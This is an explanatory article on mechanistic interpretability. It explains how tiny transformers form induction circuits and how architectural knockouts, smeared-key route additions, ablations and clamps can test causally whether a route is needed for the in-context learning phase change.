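# Architectural Knockouts in Tiny Transformers as Causal Tests of How Circuits Form

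## How a small transformer moves information, and what removing a route can test

A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights automatically, so nobody writes the procedures that the finished network carries out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those procedures from the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it runs. They usually study circuits, small groups of components that together perform one identifiable operation.

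Researchers can examine a circuit in a finished model by reading its weights or switching parts of it off, but this gives little evidence about how the circuit formed. To test that, they can use an architectural knockout, in which they retrain the model from scratch with one path for information removed. They then check whether the circuit and the behaviour it is thought to produce still appear. Much of this work uses tiny transformers of one or two layers, which take little compute to train and which researchers understand best.

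### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A transformer turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a vector, which is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers wrote. At the end, the model converts the final vector into a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and uses the logits to compute the probability of each possible next token.

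Standard transformers alternate two types of layer. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention layers move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied "attention-only" models, which have no MLP layers. They call this omission a major weakness of their work, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

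Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head has learned matrices that turn the residual stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Leaving out a scaling constant:

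$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it copies from there. Because these are separable, an experimenter can alter the keys without changing what the head copies from each position.

Because the residual stream is a sum, one can expand an attention-only network into a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output logits. In the simplest, the direct path, a token's vector reaches the output without going through any attention head. This path carries nothing between positions, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". An information route, by contrast, lets a token at one position affect the output at another.

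A single attention head is the shortest such route. It can make a token C more likely when the current token is B and a particular token A appeared anywhere earlier. Many heads in one-layer models copy by attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and making those tokens more likely. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a one-layer model in which 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads, according to one test of their weight matrices.

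Two heads in sequence make a longer route, and this needs two layers. The earlier head writes something into the residual stream and the later head reads it. If the later head reads it into its values, information has simply moved twice. If the later head builds its keys from what the earlier head wrote, the effect is quite different, because the earlier head now influences where the later one attends. This is K-composition. (Q-composition is the same thing on the query side.)

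### The induction circuit on a five-token sequence

In small two-layer attention-only models, composition seems to be used mainly to build induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that it will come next.

In the sequence X A B C A, each letter stands for an arbitrary token. The model has just read the second A and must predict the next token. B followed the first A, so B is a reasonable guess.

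In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies forward the identity of the token there. Each position then holds the identities of its own token and the previous one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | X | A | B | C | A |
| Written there by the previous-token head | nothing | X | A | B | C |
| Matches the query "A" from position 5 | no | no | yes | no | no |

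In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from the current token, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 3 encodes A even though the token there is B. The query matches this key, so the head attends to position 3. The value at position 3 comes from the token itself, so the head carries B to position 5 and raises the logit of B.

The contribution of K-composition comes down to one index. Write $e(t_j)$ for the vector of the token at position $j$. A head with no help from an earlier one computes its attention score from the two tokens at either end:

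$$s_{ij} = e(t_i)^\top M\, e(t_j)$$

With a previous-token head beneath it, the important term becomes

$$s_{ij} \approx e(t_i)^\top M'\, e(t_{j-1})$$

where $M'$ gives a high value when the two tokens are the same. The lone head has no access to $t_{j-1}$. Suppose the sequence were X D B C A instead. The head ought to ignore the B this time, but neither B nor the final A has changed, so a lone head gives B exactly the same score as before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give this as the reason why induction requires two heads in different layers.

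Induction works the same way for any tokens A and B, which makes induction heads easy to detect. Olsson and colleagues feed the model a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times and measure how much of a head's attention goes to the positions an induction head would attend to, which they call the prefix-matching score. They define an induction head as one that has a high score and also raises the logit of the token it attends to.

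This account describes the previous-token head in the first layer almost completely, but it leaves out perhaps a quarter of what the induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which found the same structure in its own two-layer models, reported a test of the account alongside the work of Olsson and colleagues. His group replaced a trained head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from deleting the head this reversed. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a simple matching rule reversed about 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%.

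Other circuits can also produce induction. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a mechanism that relies on Q-composition. An earlier head finds where the current token last occurred and copies that position's number forward, and the induction head then shifts the number by one to attend to the next token. The models they trained themselves could not do this, because those models keep positional information out of the residual stream. So the route an experimenter must cut to prevent induction depends on the architecture.

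### The in-context learning score and the phase change

Language models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its beginning, because they have more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" in this broad sense. (Others reserve the term for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.) The measure relies on the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. Averaged over many texts, the in-context learning score is

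$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500}$$

so a higher score means more benefit from the intervening 450 tokens. The choice of 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary, and other choices gave much the same picture.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed level. A score of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. They place this phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, although their technical details put it at about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply over the same period. The overall loss curve also has its only visible bump there, even though it averages over many different predictions.

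The errors changed as induction would suggest. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which occurs repeatedly. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

After the phase change, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters both score about 0.4. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score does not measure gains made that early. Models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how well they use context.

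The date of the phase change is also a property of the training set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many combinations of batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and context size $C$ (tokens per sequence). The number of training tokens at which induction heads emerged followed

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

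and model size made no significant difference. Reported emergence points run from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size delays emergence by about 55% if one counts tokens, and brings it forward by about 23% if one counts updates. A claim that some change of architecture makes a circuit form "earlier" means little unless both models share the same batch and context sizes.

Induction heads appear and the score jumps at the same time in so many models that coincidence is unlikely. The natural reading is that the heads cause the jump, but Olsson and colleagues point out that both could have a common cause. The model may acquire at this point a general ability to pass information from one layer to the next through the residual stream. Induction heads would then appear, along with any other mechanism that needs heads in sequence, and together they would raise the score.

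The observations are also less informative than the number of models suggests. The large models had only about 15 snapshots, taken at doubling intervals, so events that happened at different times could look simultaneous. Each model was trained once, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues repeated some small models on a different dataset, with the same result, and found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain the jump. However, the small models' learning rate was still increasing until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of their phase change. Observing more models would not rule out a common cause, because that requires changing the route while keeping everything else the same.

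### What follows if a behaviour needs a route

The hypothesis is that a behaviour C depends on an information route R. For in-context learning, C is the jump in the score and R is the path that gets the previous token into the key. This hypothesis leads to four predictions about models trained from scratch.

| Change before training | Predicted result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Remove R | C does not appear | R is necessary, with this architecture, data and length of training |
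| Add R to a model that lacks it | C appears | R is sufficient, given the rest of the model |
| Make R easier to learn | C appears earlier | Learning R is a step that delays C |
| Any of the above | Unrelated abilities stay the same | The effect is specific to R |

The removal test is the most direct. If C appears anyway, R was not necessary. The ordinary model may never have used R, or training may have reached the same behaviour by another route, which is called compensation. If C appears late or weakly, R helps but is not necessary. If C does not appear, the experimenter still needs an intact control model trained on the same data to show that C would have formed with R in place, because the training data could also explain its absence. Aoyama and colleagues found that two-layer models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads, although their architecture allowed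 it. Short contexts contain few repetitions, so induction would have helped little.

Removal can also take out more than the route being tested. One-layer models never show the phase change, an observation that Olsson and colleagues call "pretty weak evidence" by itself. These models lack a whole layer of heads and weights as well as the two-head route.

Adding R tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, which the hypothesis does not claim. If the behaviour also needs other things, adding R alone will fail, even though R may still be necessary. When adding R does work, the result is informative because it isolates R from the rest of what a deeper model has. The best-known case gives a one-layer model "smeared keys", which are a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key. A positive result there identifies a minimal mechanism for the behaviour, but does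 not show whether larger models, which have far more routes, rely on that mechanism alone.

The timing prediction rests on an idea about why circuits form suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate it with a toy problem in which three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ must jointly match a target (marked with stars):

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j,k} \left( a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k \right)^2$$

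The gradient for each vector contains the other two as factors. While all three are small, their gradients are small too, and the loss stays on a plateau. Once they start to grow, each speeds up the others and the loss falls steeply. If $c$ starts at its final value, the loss falls sooner. If $b$ and $c$ both do, there is no plateau, and $a$ approaches its target along a smooth exponential curve. A circuit whose parts are useless without each other should behave similarly, so supplying one part should make the whole circuit form earlier.

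R could be necessary even if the improvement comes at the usual time, since another part may be causing the delay. If R is one of several contributors, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

Testing unrelated abilities helps distinguish a specific effect from a change that damages or improves the model overall. These tests are especially important for the in-context learning score because it is a difference between two losses. A modification that made the model worse at token 50 and left token 500 unchanged would raise the score. Researchers can detect this by reporting both losses separately, and by checking predictions that depend only on the current token, which the direct path can make on its own.

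### Knockouts, ablations and clamps

Retraining is only one way to intervene on a circuit, and the results of different interventions do not substitute for each other.

An architectural knockout shows whether training can produce the behaviour without the route. A test-time ablation switches off a component of a trained model, without retraining it, and shows whether that model relies on the component. Olsson and colleagues describe their ablations as "knocking out" heads and compare them loosely to gene knockouts in biology. A model trained without the route is arguably the closer parallel, since a knockout mouse develops without the gene from the start, and its body may compensate.

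The two tests can give different results without contradicting each other. If ablation destroys a behaviour but a model trained without the route still learns it, the ordinary model uses the route, but training does not require it. If ablation has no effect, the component may still have contributed to the behaviour, because other components can compensate when it is removed. In a small network that Singh and colleagues trained, the strongest induction head could reach 98% accuracy on its own, yet deleting it lowered the full network's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

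The result of an ablation also depends on how it is done. Olsson and colleagues mainly report a version that runs the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second removes one head's output while forcing all the patterns to stay as recorded. This isolates the content that a head contributes. But ablating a previous-token head this way leaves the induction head attending to the right place, because the recorded patterns already include the effect of K-composition. An experimenter who used only this version could easily conclude that the previous-token head was unimportant.

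A clamp holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the model learns. Singh and colleagues developed the method to study circuit formation, inspired by optogenetics, a neuroscience technique for precisely controlling chosen neurons. For example, researchers can give a first-layer head perfect previous-token attention from the first training step and measure how quickly the rest of the circuit forms. This shows which parts of a circuit delay the formation of the others. Ablating successive snapshots of an ordinary training run cannot show this, because the parts have already developed together by the time each snapshot is taken.

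Clamping a head's output to zero throughout training amounts to an architectural knockout of that head. Clamping it to an ideal value is a stronger intervention than adding a route, because training may not use an added route, whereas the clamp supplies the finished component, possibly in a cleaner form than training would ever produce.

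## Removing the second attention layer

The simplest architectural knockout deletes the second attention layer of a two-layer transformer before training. This removes every route through two heads in sequence, including the one that induction heads use. The direct path from each token to the prediction at its own position remains, as do routes through a single head.

### What a single head can compare

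In a one-layer model, each head reads the residual stream before any other head has written to it. Its attention score therefore depends on the current token, the attended token and their positions, but not on the token before the attended one. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), B and the second A in the sequence A B … A initially share no information. The head can find the first A because the two tokens match, but that is one position before B. The value there holds A, so the head would predict A again.

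Positional information does not solve the problem. A head can learn to attend one position back and write A into the position that holds B, but the heads in a layer work in parallel, so none of them can use that result to build its keys. A head can also learn to look back a fixed distance from the final A, but this helps only when the repetition is at that distance.

Tokens do affect each other in one way, because they compete for attention. With $s_{ij}$ as the attention score, the softmax divides each token's contribution by a total over all positions:

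$$\text{output}_i = W_O\, \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Each term in either sum still depends on only one earlier position, so the head never processes two neighbouring tokens as a pair. An MLP layer after the head can transform the result in complicated ways, but it can use only these totals.

### One-layer models trained on text and on artificial sequences

Olsson and colleagues trained small models with one to six layers, both with and without MLPs. Each model had a 768-dimensional residual stream and 12 heads per layer, and trained on about 10 billion tokens. The one-layer models formed no induction heads, never developed substantial in-context learning, and had no bump in their loss curves. The deeper models' loss curves first separated from the one-layer curve at the phase change. Olsson and colleagues also tracked each model's predictions on 10,000 tokens over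 training, projected onto the two directions in which the predictions varied most. Only the deeper models' predictions changed direction abruptly during the phase change.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares early training more closely, using attention-only models with one and two layers. Both models came closest to predicting from the current token alone at the same checkpoint, after 900 updates or about 92 million tokens. At that checkpoint, both also began to benefit from positional information and to predict common short phrases. The missing layer made no visible difference to these early abilities, whereas a model that was worse from the start would have diverged earlier.

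However, Hoogland and colleagues saw a noticeable bump in the one-layer model's loss, so a bump is not a reliable sign of induction heads. Its absence in Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models may be partly due to their training set-up. Prefix-matching scores and the in-context learning score are better evidence because they measure the circuit and the behaviour more directly.

Ordinary text also makes it hard to tell which predictions need induction. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) avoided this by generating artificial sequences from an alphabet of 65 characters. Most characters followed each other with the frequencies found in a sample of Shakespeare. Within a sequence, however, each of a few "trigger" characters was always followed by the same output character, and this pairing changed between sequences. For example, "a" might always be followed by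 "k" in one sequence and by "r" in another. A model cannot memorise such pairings during training, so it has to find them in the context.

Bietti and colleagues measured accuracy on the output characters after a trigger's first appearance. A two-layer model with one head per layer scored over 99% when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied between sequences. Its first-layer head always attended to the previous token, and its second-layer head behaved as an induction head. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

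That is still far above the 1.5% expected from guessing among 65 characters, but it probably does not mean the model had learned half of induction. Triggers were mostly common characters, so their outputs appeared unusually often in the sequence. A head that spreads its attention evenly can raise the probability of these over-represented characters without matching each one to its trigger. Bietti and colleagues found that a simplified two-layer model goes through a similar stage, learning from evenly spread attention before its heads focus on the right positions.

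They suggest that the gap may arise because three-way interactions are difficult to model with one attention layer. Induction involves such an interaction, because the model must relate the current token, a candidate for the next token, and the token that preceded the candidate. But a failure in training cannot show that one layer is incapable of this, because suitable weights might exist that training didn't find.

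### How large a one-layer model would have to be

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit that holds however the model is trained. In their version of the task, the model must output, for every token in a sequence of length $n$, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if there was none. They measure size as the product of the number of heads $h$, the embedding dimension $m$ and the bits of numerical precision $p$. A one-layer transformer that solves the task, even with an alphabet of three symbols, must satisfy

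$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that its size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

The proof relies on a standard communication problem. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has the position of one of them. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing the position, and Bob must then name the bit. She has to send at least $k$ bits. With fewer, there would be more possible strings than messages, so two strings would produce the same message, and Bob would sometimes be wrong about a bit on which they differ.

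Now suppose that a one-layer transformer can solve the induction task. Alice and Bob can use it to solve their own problem by building a sequence together. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob places a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and a final question mark ends the sequence. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the second, they get:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
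|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Known to | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

The earlier question mark comes just before Alice's second bit, so the model's correct output at position 9 is the answer Bob needs. Neither of them knows the whole sequence, but they can still compute this output, because each sum in a head's output has one term per position. Both know the query, since the last token is always a question mark. They can therefore split the sums into Alice's part and Bob's part:

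$$\frac{N_A + N_B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

For each head, Alice sends the vector $N_A / Z_A$, which has $m$ components, and the single number $\log Z_A$. Sanford and colleagues show that she can round these numbers and send everything in at most $C\,hmp$ bits, for some constant $C$. Bob adds his own part and computes the model's output. Alice must have sent at least $k$ bits, and $k = (n-1)/2$, so

$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

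This argument fails when there is a second layer. After the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions can contain information about Bob's tokens, so Alice can no longer calculate her share of the second layer's sums by herself. For example, a previous-token head copies each of Bob's tokens into the position of the bit that follows it.

Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and precision that grows only logarithmically with the sequence length $n$. Doubling $n$ doubles the minimum size of a one-layer solution but adds only a constant number of bits of precision to the two-layer one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers also suffice for induction that matches on the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$. An earlier construction used three layers.

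Sanford and colleagues proved a weaker result than their paper's title suggests. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states more carefully that one layer cannot perform induction if the model's size is fixed or grows more slowly than the sequence length. For any given length, a large enough one-layer model would succeed. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which a single attention layer packs the whole input into the binary digits of one number and a sufficiently large MLP then computes any function of the input. The attention layer does no matching, and the MLP in effect contains the answer to every possible input.

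The theorem does not explain why the one-layer language models failed, either. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and, say, 16 bits of precision, the one-layer model of Olsson and colleagues has $hmp = 147{,}456$. Its context was 8,192 tokens, so $(n-1)/2$ is about 4,096, and dividing by $C$ lowers the requirement further, since Alice sends several bits for each bit of precision. The model's $hmp$ is therefore at least 36 times what the bound requires. The model might still be unable to perform induction, because a lower bound does not guarantee that a model above it will succeed. The theorem also requires a correct answer on every sequence, whereas a language model would gain from induction that worked most of the time. The failure on text is therefore an experimental finding about what training produces at this size, and the theorem only makes it less surprising.

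### What else disappears with the layer

The comparison does rule out ordinary copying heads as the sole cause of the phase change. Olsson and colleagues identify them as the only plausible source of in-context learning in two-layer attention-only models besides induction heads, but one-layer models have plenty of copying heads and still show little in-context learning.

It is much harder to attribute the missing phase change to induction heads in particular. Deleting a layer also deletes weights, and a smaller model might fail for that reason. Hoogland and colleagues' one-layer model had 3,091,336 parameters, and their two-layer model had 3,355,016. The difference is only 8% because most of the parameters convert tokens to vectors and back, but the one-layer model had half as many attention weights.

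An MLP layer of the usual proportions has twice as many weights as an attention layer, so a one-layer model with an MLP has about 50% more weights, excluding those that handle the vocabulary, than a two-layer attention-only model. Yet Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change only in models with more than one layer. A shortage of weights is therefore unlikely to explain why one-layer models lack it. The comparison also counts against the lack of an extra processing step as the explanation, because the MLP adds such a step, although it doesn't move information between positions.

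The one-layer models also had half as many heads as the two-layer models, 12 instead of 24. In the experiment by Bietti and colleagues, the two-layer model had two heads and the one-layer model had one. In both experiments, a one-layer model with as many heads as the two-layer model would be a better control.

None of these controls would address the most serious confound, which is that deleting the second layer also removes every other way of combining two heads. With 12 heads per layer, there are 144 pairs of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. The second-layer head can read the first-layer head's output into its queries, keys or values, which makes 432 combinations, and an induction circuit needs one of them. A one-layer model would therefore not show the phase change even if the cause were a general ability to combine heads, so the result cannot distinguish that explanation from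 induction heads.

This matters more for large models, because a small model has few heads available for composition beyond induction heads. Olsson and colleagues consider it possible that many kinds of composition form together during the phase change, and that above some model size the other kinds contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

A more selective experiment would change only whether a key can contain information about the previous token. One version keeps the single layer and adds that information to the keys, but not to the queries or values. The number of heads, width, data, data order, batch size and context size must match those of the ordinary one-layer model. Since no head in either model receives another's output, a jump in the in-context learning score could not come from some other combination of heads.

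The opposite version keeps both layers and all their weights, but makes the second layer build its keys from the original token vectors. Its queries and values can still draw on the first layer, so Q-composition and V-composition remain possible. This is more selective than deleting the layer, although it blocks all K-composition, not just the kind that involves a previous-token head. A narrower knockout would leave the second layer unchanged and prevent first-layer heads from attending one position back. But the model might learn a workaround, because when a phrase of several tokens repeats, it can match the two copies by comparing tokens two and three positions back, without using the previous token.

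## Letting keys see the previous token in a one-layer model

Olsson and colleagues trained a one-layer model with information about the previous token added to its keys, a design they call a "smeared key" architecture. This is a route addition, which means training a model from scratch with an information route that the standard architecture lacks.

### One extra number per head

An ordinary head computes the key $k_j$ from the residual stream at position $j$ alone. In the modified models, each head $h$ has one additional trainable number, $\alpha^h$, and replaces its keys with a mixture:

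$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

The logistic function $\sigma(\alpha) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. The head has ordinary keys when the proportion is close to 1, and each position has the key of the token before it when the proportion is close to 0. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same. Training adjusts $\alpha^h$ along with the other weights, so keys can stay almost unmixed in a head where the previous token isn't useful.

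Writing $\sigma$ for this proportion and leaving positional information aside, the attention score in a one-layer model becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sigma\, e(t_i)^\top M\, e(t_j) + (1-\sigma)\, e(t_i)^\top M\, e(t_{j-1})$$

The second term contains $t_{j-1}$, which an ordinary head cannot use on its own. The smeared key uses one number to make $t_{j-1}$ available, replacing the previous-token head and the K-composition that would otherwise connect it to the induction head.

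The model still has to learn everything else. The query and key matrices must produce an $M$ that gives a high score when two tokens are the same. The values and the output matrix must copy the attended token into the prediction. Training must also make $\sigma$ low enough for the second term to matter, a step that a clamped previous-token head would not require.

A smeared key also separates the previous token from the current one less well than a previous-token head does. In Redwood Research's two-layer models, Scherlis found that the previous-token head copies information about the previous token into a new subspace of the residual stream, where it does not overlap with the current token. The induction head can therefore read one and ignore the other. A head with smeared keys cannot do this, because the same matrix $M$ appears in both terms. If its query matches positions where the previous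 token was A, it also matches positions where the current token is A, and $\sigma$ alone determines which match is stronger.

The modification leaves the values unchanged. Induction depends on this because the head has to find B by the token before it and then copy B. If the values were mixed in the same proportion as the keys, a head with $\sigma = 0.1$ would attend to the right position but retrieve a vector that was nine tenths A. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes a later design that treats keys and values separately.

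Smeared keys also violate an assumption behind the size limit that Sanford and colleagues proved for one-layer transformers. Their proof assumes that Alice can calculate her share of the attention sums from her own bits. With smeared keys she can't, because the key at each of her positions depends partly on Bob's token just before it.

### Attention in the sequence X A B C A

The effect is easiest to see in the five-token sequence from earlier, where the model has just read the second A and should predict B. Suppose the token vectors are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is perpendicular to the others, and the head has already learned to match identical tokens, with scores multiplied by 10. A full match then scores 10 and a mismatch scores 0.

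| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | X | A | B | C | A |
| Previous token | none | X | A | B | C |
| Score from the final A | 0 | $10\sigma$ | $10(1-\sigma)$ | 0 | $10\sigma$ |

After the softmax, the weight on B is

$$a_B = \frac{e^{10(1-\sigma)}}{e^{10(1-\sigma)} + 2e^{10\sigma} + 2}$$

| $\sigma$ | Score of B | Score of each A | Attention to B | Attention to both As |
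|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.0007 |

With ordinary keys, the head attends almost entirely to the two As, so copying would make it predict A again. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it attends almost entirely to B.

B's weight is $e^{10(1-2\sigma)}$ times that of either A, so B gets more weight than either A only when $\sigma$ is below 0.5. Larger query and key weights would increase the multiplier and sharpen the attention, but when $\sigma$ is exactly 0.5, B would still get at most a third of it.

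Even that would be useful. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the head raises the logits of both A and B, but the direct path, which depends only on the current token, can learn to lower that token's logit. That would cancel the contribution from the As and leave B well ahead of X and C. If $\alpha$ starts at zero, $\sigma$ starts at 0.5, so matching and copying could improve predictions before training had changed $\alpha$.

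A multiplier of 10 would not be enough for a long text. In a context of 8,192 tokens with one earlier A, a head with $\sigma = 0.1$ would give B only about half of its attention, because more than 8,000 irrelevant positions would each take a small share. Doubling the multiplier to 20 would bring B's share back above 0.999. The start of the text is also an exception, because the first key is unmixed. In the sequence A B C A, the first A would score 10 and B would score 9, so B would get 0.27 of the attention.

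Real token vectors are not orthonormal either. The models Olsson and colleagues trained had to represent a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens in only 768 dimensions. The calculation therefore shows that one layer with smeared keys can carry out induction, but only an experiment can show whether training finds this solution.

### What happened in the trained models

Olsson and colleagues trained models with smeared keys and, for each one, an ordinary control model trained in the same way. Like the other small models, all of them had 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream, and were trained on 10 billion tokens. The training data mixed web pages, books and other text, and about a tenth of it was Python code. They saved 200 snapshots of each model, about one every 50 million tokens, which is often enough to date the phase change fairly well.

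The modification adds 12 parameters to a one-layer model and 24 to a two-layer model. A single attention layer of this width normally has about 2.4 million weights. Model size therefore can't plausibly explain a difference between a smeared model and its control, though it might if an experimenter had deleted a layer.

Olsson and colleagues predicted from the induction hypothesis that a one-layer model with smeared keys would go through the phase change. They added that the change "perhaps might happen earlier" in deeper models. A second rise at the usual time would have suggested other major causes.

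The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, but its control did not. In the two-layer model, smeared keys made the phase change come earlier than in the control. Olsson and colleagues show these results as curves, but they don't state in the text how high the one-layer model's in-context learning score rose or how many tokens earlier the two-layer model changed. The missing number matters most for the one-layer model. If its score reached the 0.4 nats typical of deeper models, the previous-token route would be enough to explain the full increase, while a smaller rise would leave room for other mechanisms.

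The one-layer result shows that a large improvement is possible without a general ability to combine heads, which deleting a layer could not show. Part of an ordinary two-layer model's improvement might still depend on that ability, and the timing result helps test this. Smeared keys don't obviously make other combinations of heads easier to learn, so any improvement that depended on those combinations should have come at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues mention no second rise in the smeared model at that point.

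The timing comparison is fair because both models used the same batch size, context size and learning-rate schedule. But while the learning rate is still increasing, equal numbers of tokens don't represent equal amounts of training. If the rate increased steadily from zero over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a model at 0.75 billion tokens would have had only a quarter of the cumulative learning rate of a model at 1.5 billion. A lead measured in tokens would then understate how much sooner the circuit formed.

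The earlier phase change is also weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the one-layer result. Olsson and colleagues predicted only that it might happen, and its absence would have been easy to explain, since learning to match tokens might have been the slow step.

### Runs, data and model sizes

Each model was trained only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results vary with the random initial weights. Chance is unlikely to explain the one-layer result, because the model with smeared keys went through the phase change and none of the ordinary one-layer models did. The two-layer result is less certain, because both models went through the phase change and differed only in when. Two ordinary models with different initial weights might also differ in timing, and the size of that difference is unknown without repeated runs.

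A smeared model and its control trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference in the text can't explain a difference in their results. However, the finding comes from only one sequence of training data. Olsson and colleagues did not repeat the smeared-model experiment on their second dataset, which consisted only of books.

They also describe the range of models inconsistently. In the main text, they say that in-context learning forms earlier "for two-layer and larger models", but in the technical details they say that they present smeared models with only one and two layers. The total of 34 models supports the second statement. There are 24 ordinary small models (one to six layers, with and without MLPs, on two datasets) and six full-scale models. The remaining four are the two smeared models and their two controls, so they published no results for smeared models with more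 than two layers.

By the same count, the smeared models cannot have included versions both with and without MLPs, because that would have taken eight models, so one of the two kinds was probably never tested with smeared keys.

### Uses of a smeared key besides induction

A smeared key lets a head do more than induction. The head can attend to a position based on any property of the token before it, whether or not that token matches the current one.

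For instance, a head could learn to attend to whatever followed "Mr" earlier in the text. When a name is likely to come next, the head could raise the probability of the names it has found this way. An ordinary head can do something similar for names that are common in the training data, but it can't recognise an unfamiliar name by the title before it. In Python code, a head could similarly use "def" to find the names of functions defined earlier. Text usually contains more such names by token 500 than by token 50, so this ability would raise the in-context learning score without any induction.

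A head could also recognise pairs of tokens. The smeared score is a sum of two parts, which the softmax turns into a product of exponentials, so a head can attend strongly to "York" after "New" and less to "York" after "of".

Olsson and colleagues state that induction heads and in-context learning changed together when they altered the architecture, which makes induction the most likely explanation. Their prefix-matching test uses random tokens, so a head that only attends to names after "Mr" would not pass it. But the presence of induction heads does not show how much of the improvement they produced. Other heads in the same layer could have used their smeared keys differently and contributed the rest.

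The trained models could provide more evidence on this. A head can prefer B to A in the way described above only if its $\sigma$ has fallen below 0.5, so the learned values of $\alpha$ would show which heads rely heavily on the previous token. Setting $\sigma$ to 1 in a trained model would ablate the route at test time, and one could then check whether the predictions that became worse were mainly repetitions of earlier sequences. Olsson and colleagues include neither check in their discussion of smeared keys.

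They also report no control model with an unrelated route added. Such a control would show whether keys have to contain the previous token or whether almost any extra source of nearby information would help. One option is to smear the queries, so that each mixes the current token with the previous one. A head could then find an earlier copy of either token, but it would still copy that token and not the one after it. Another option is to mix each key with the key from two positions back. This adds the same number of parameters and almost the same operation, but it would direct the head to the token after the correct one. If the score rose in either control, induction could not be the whole explanation.

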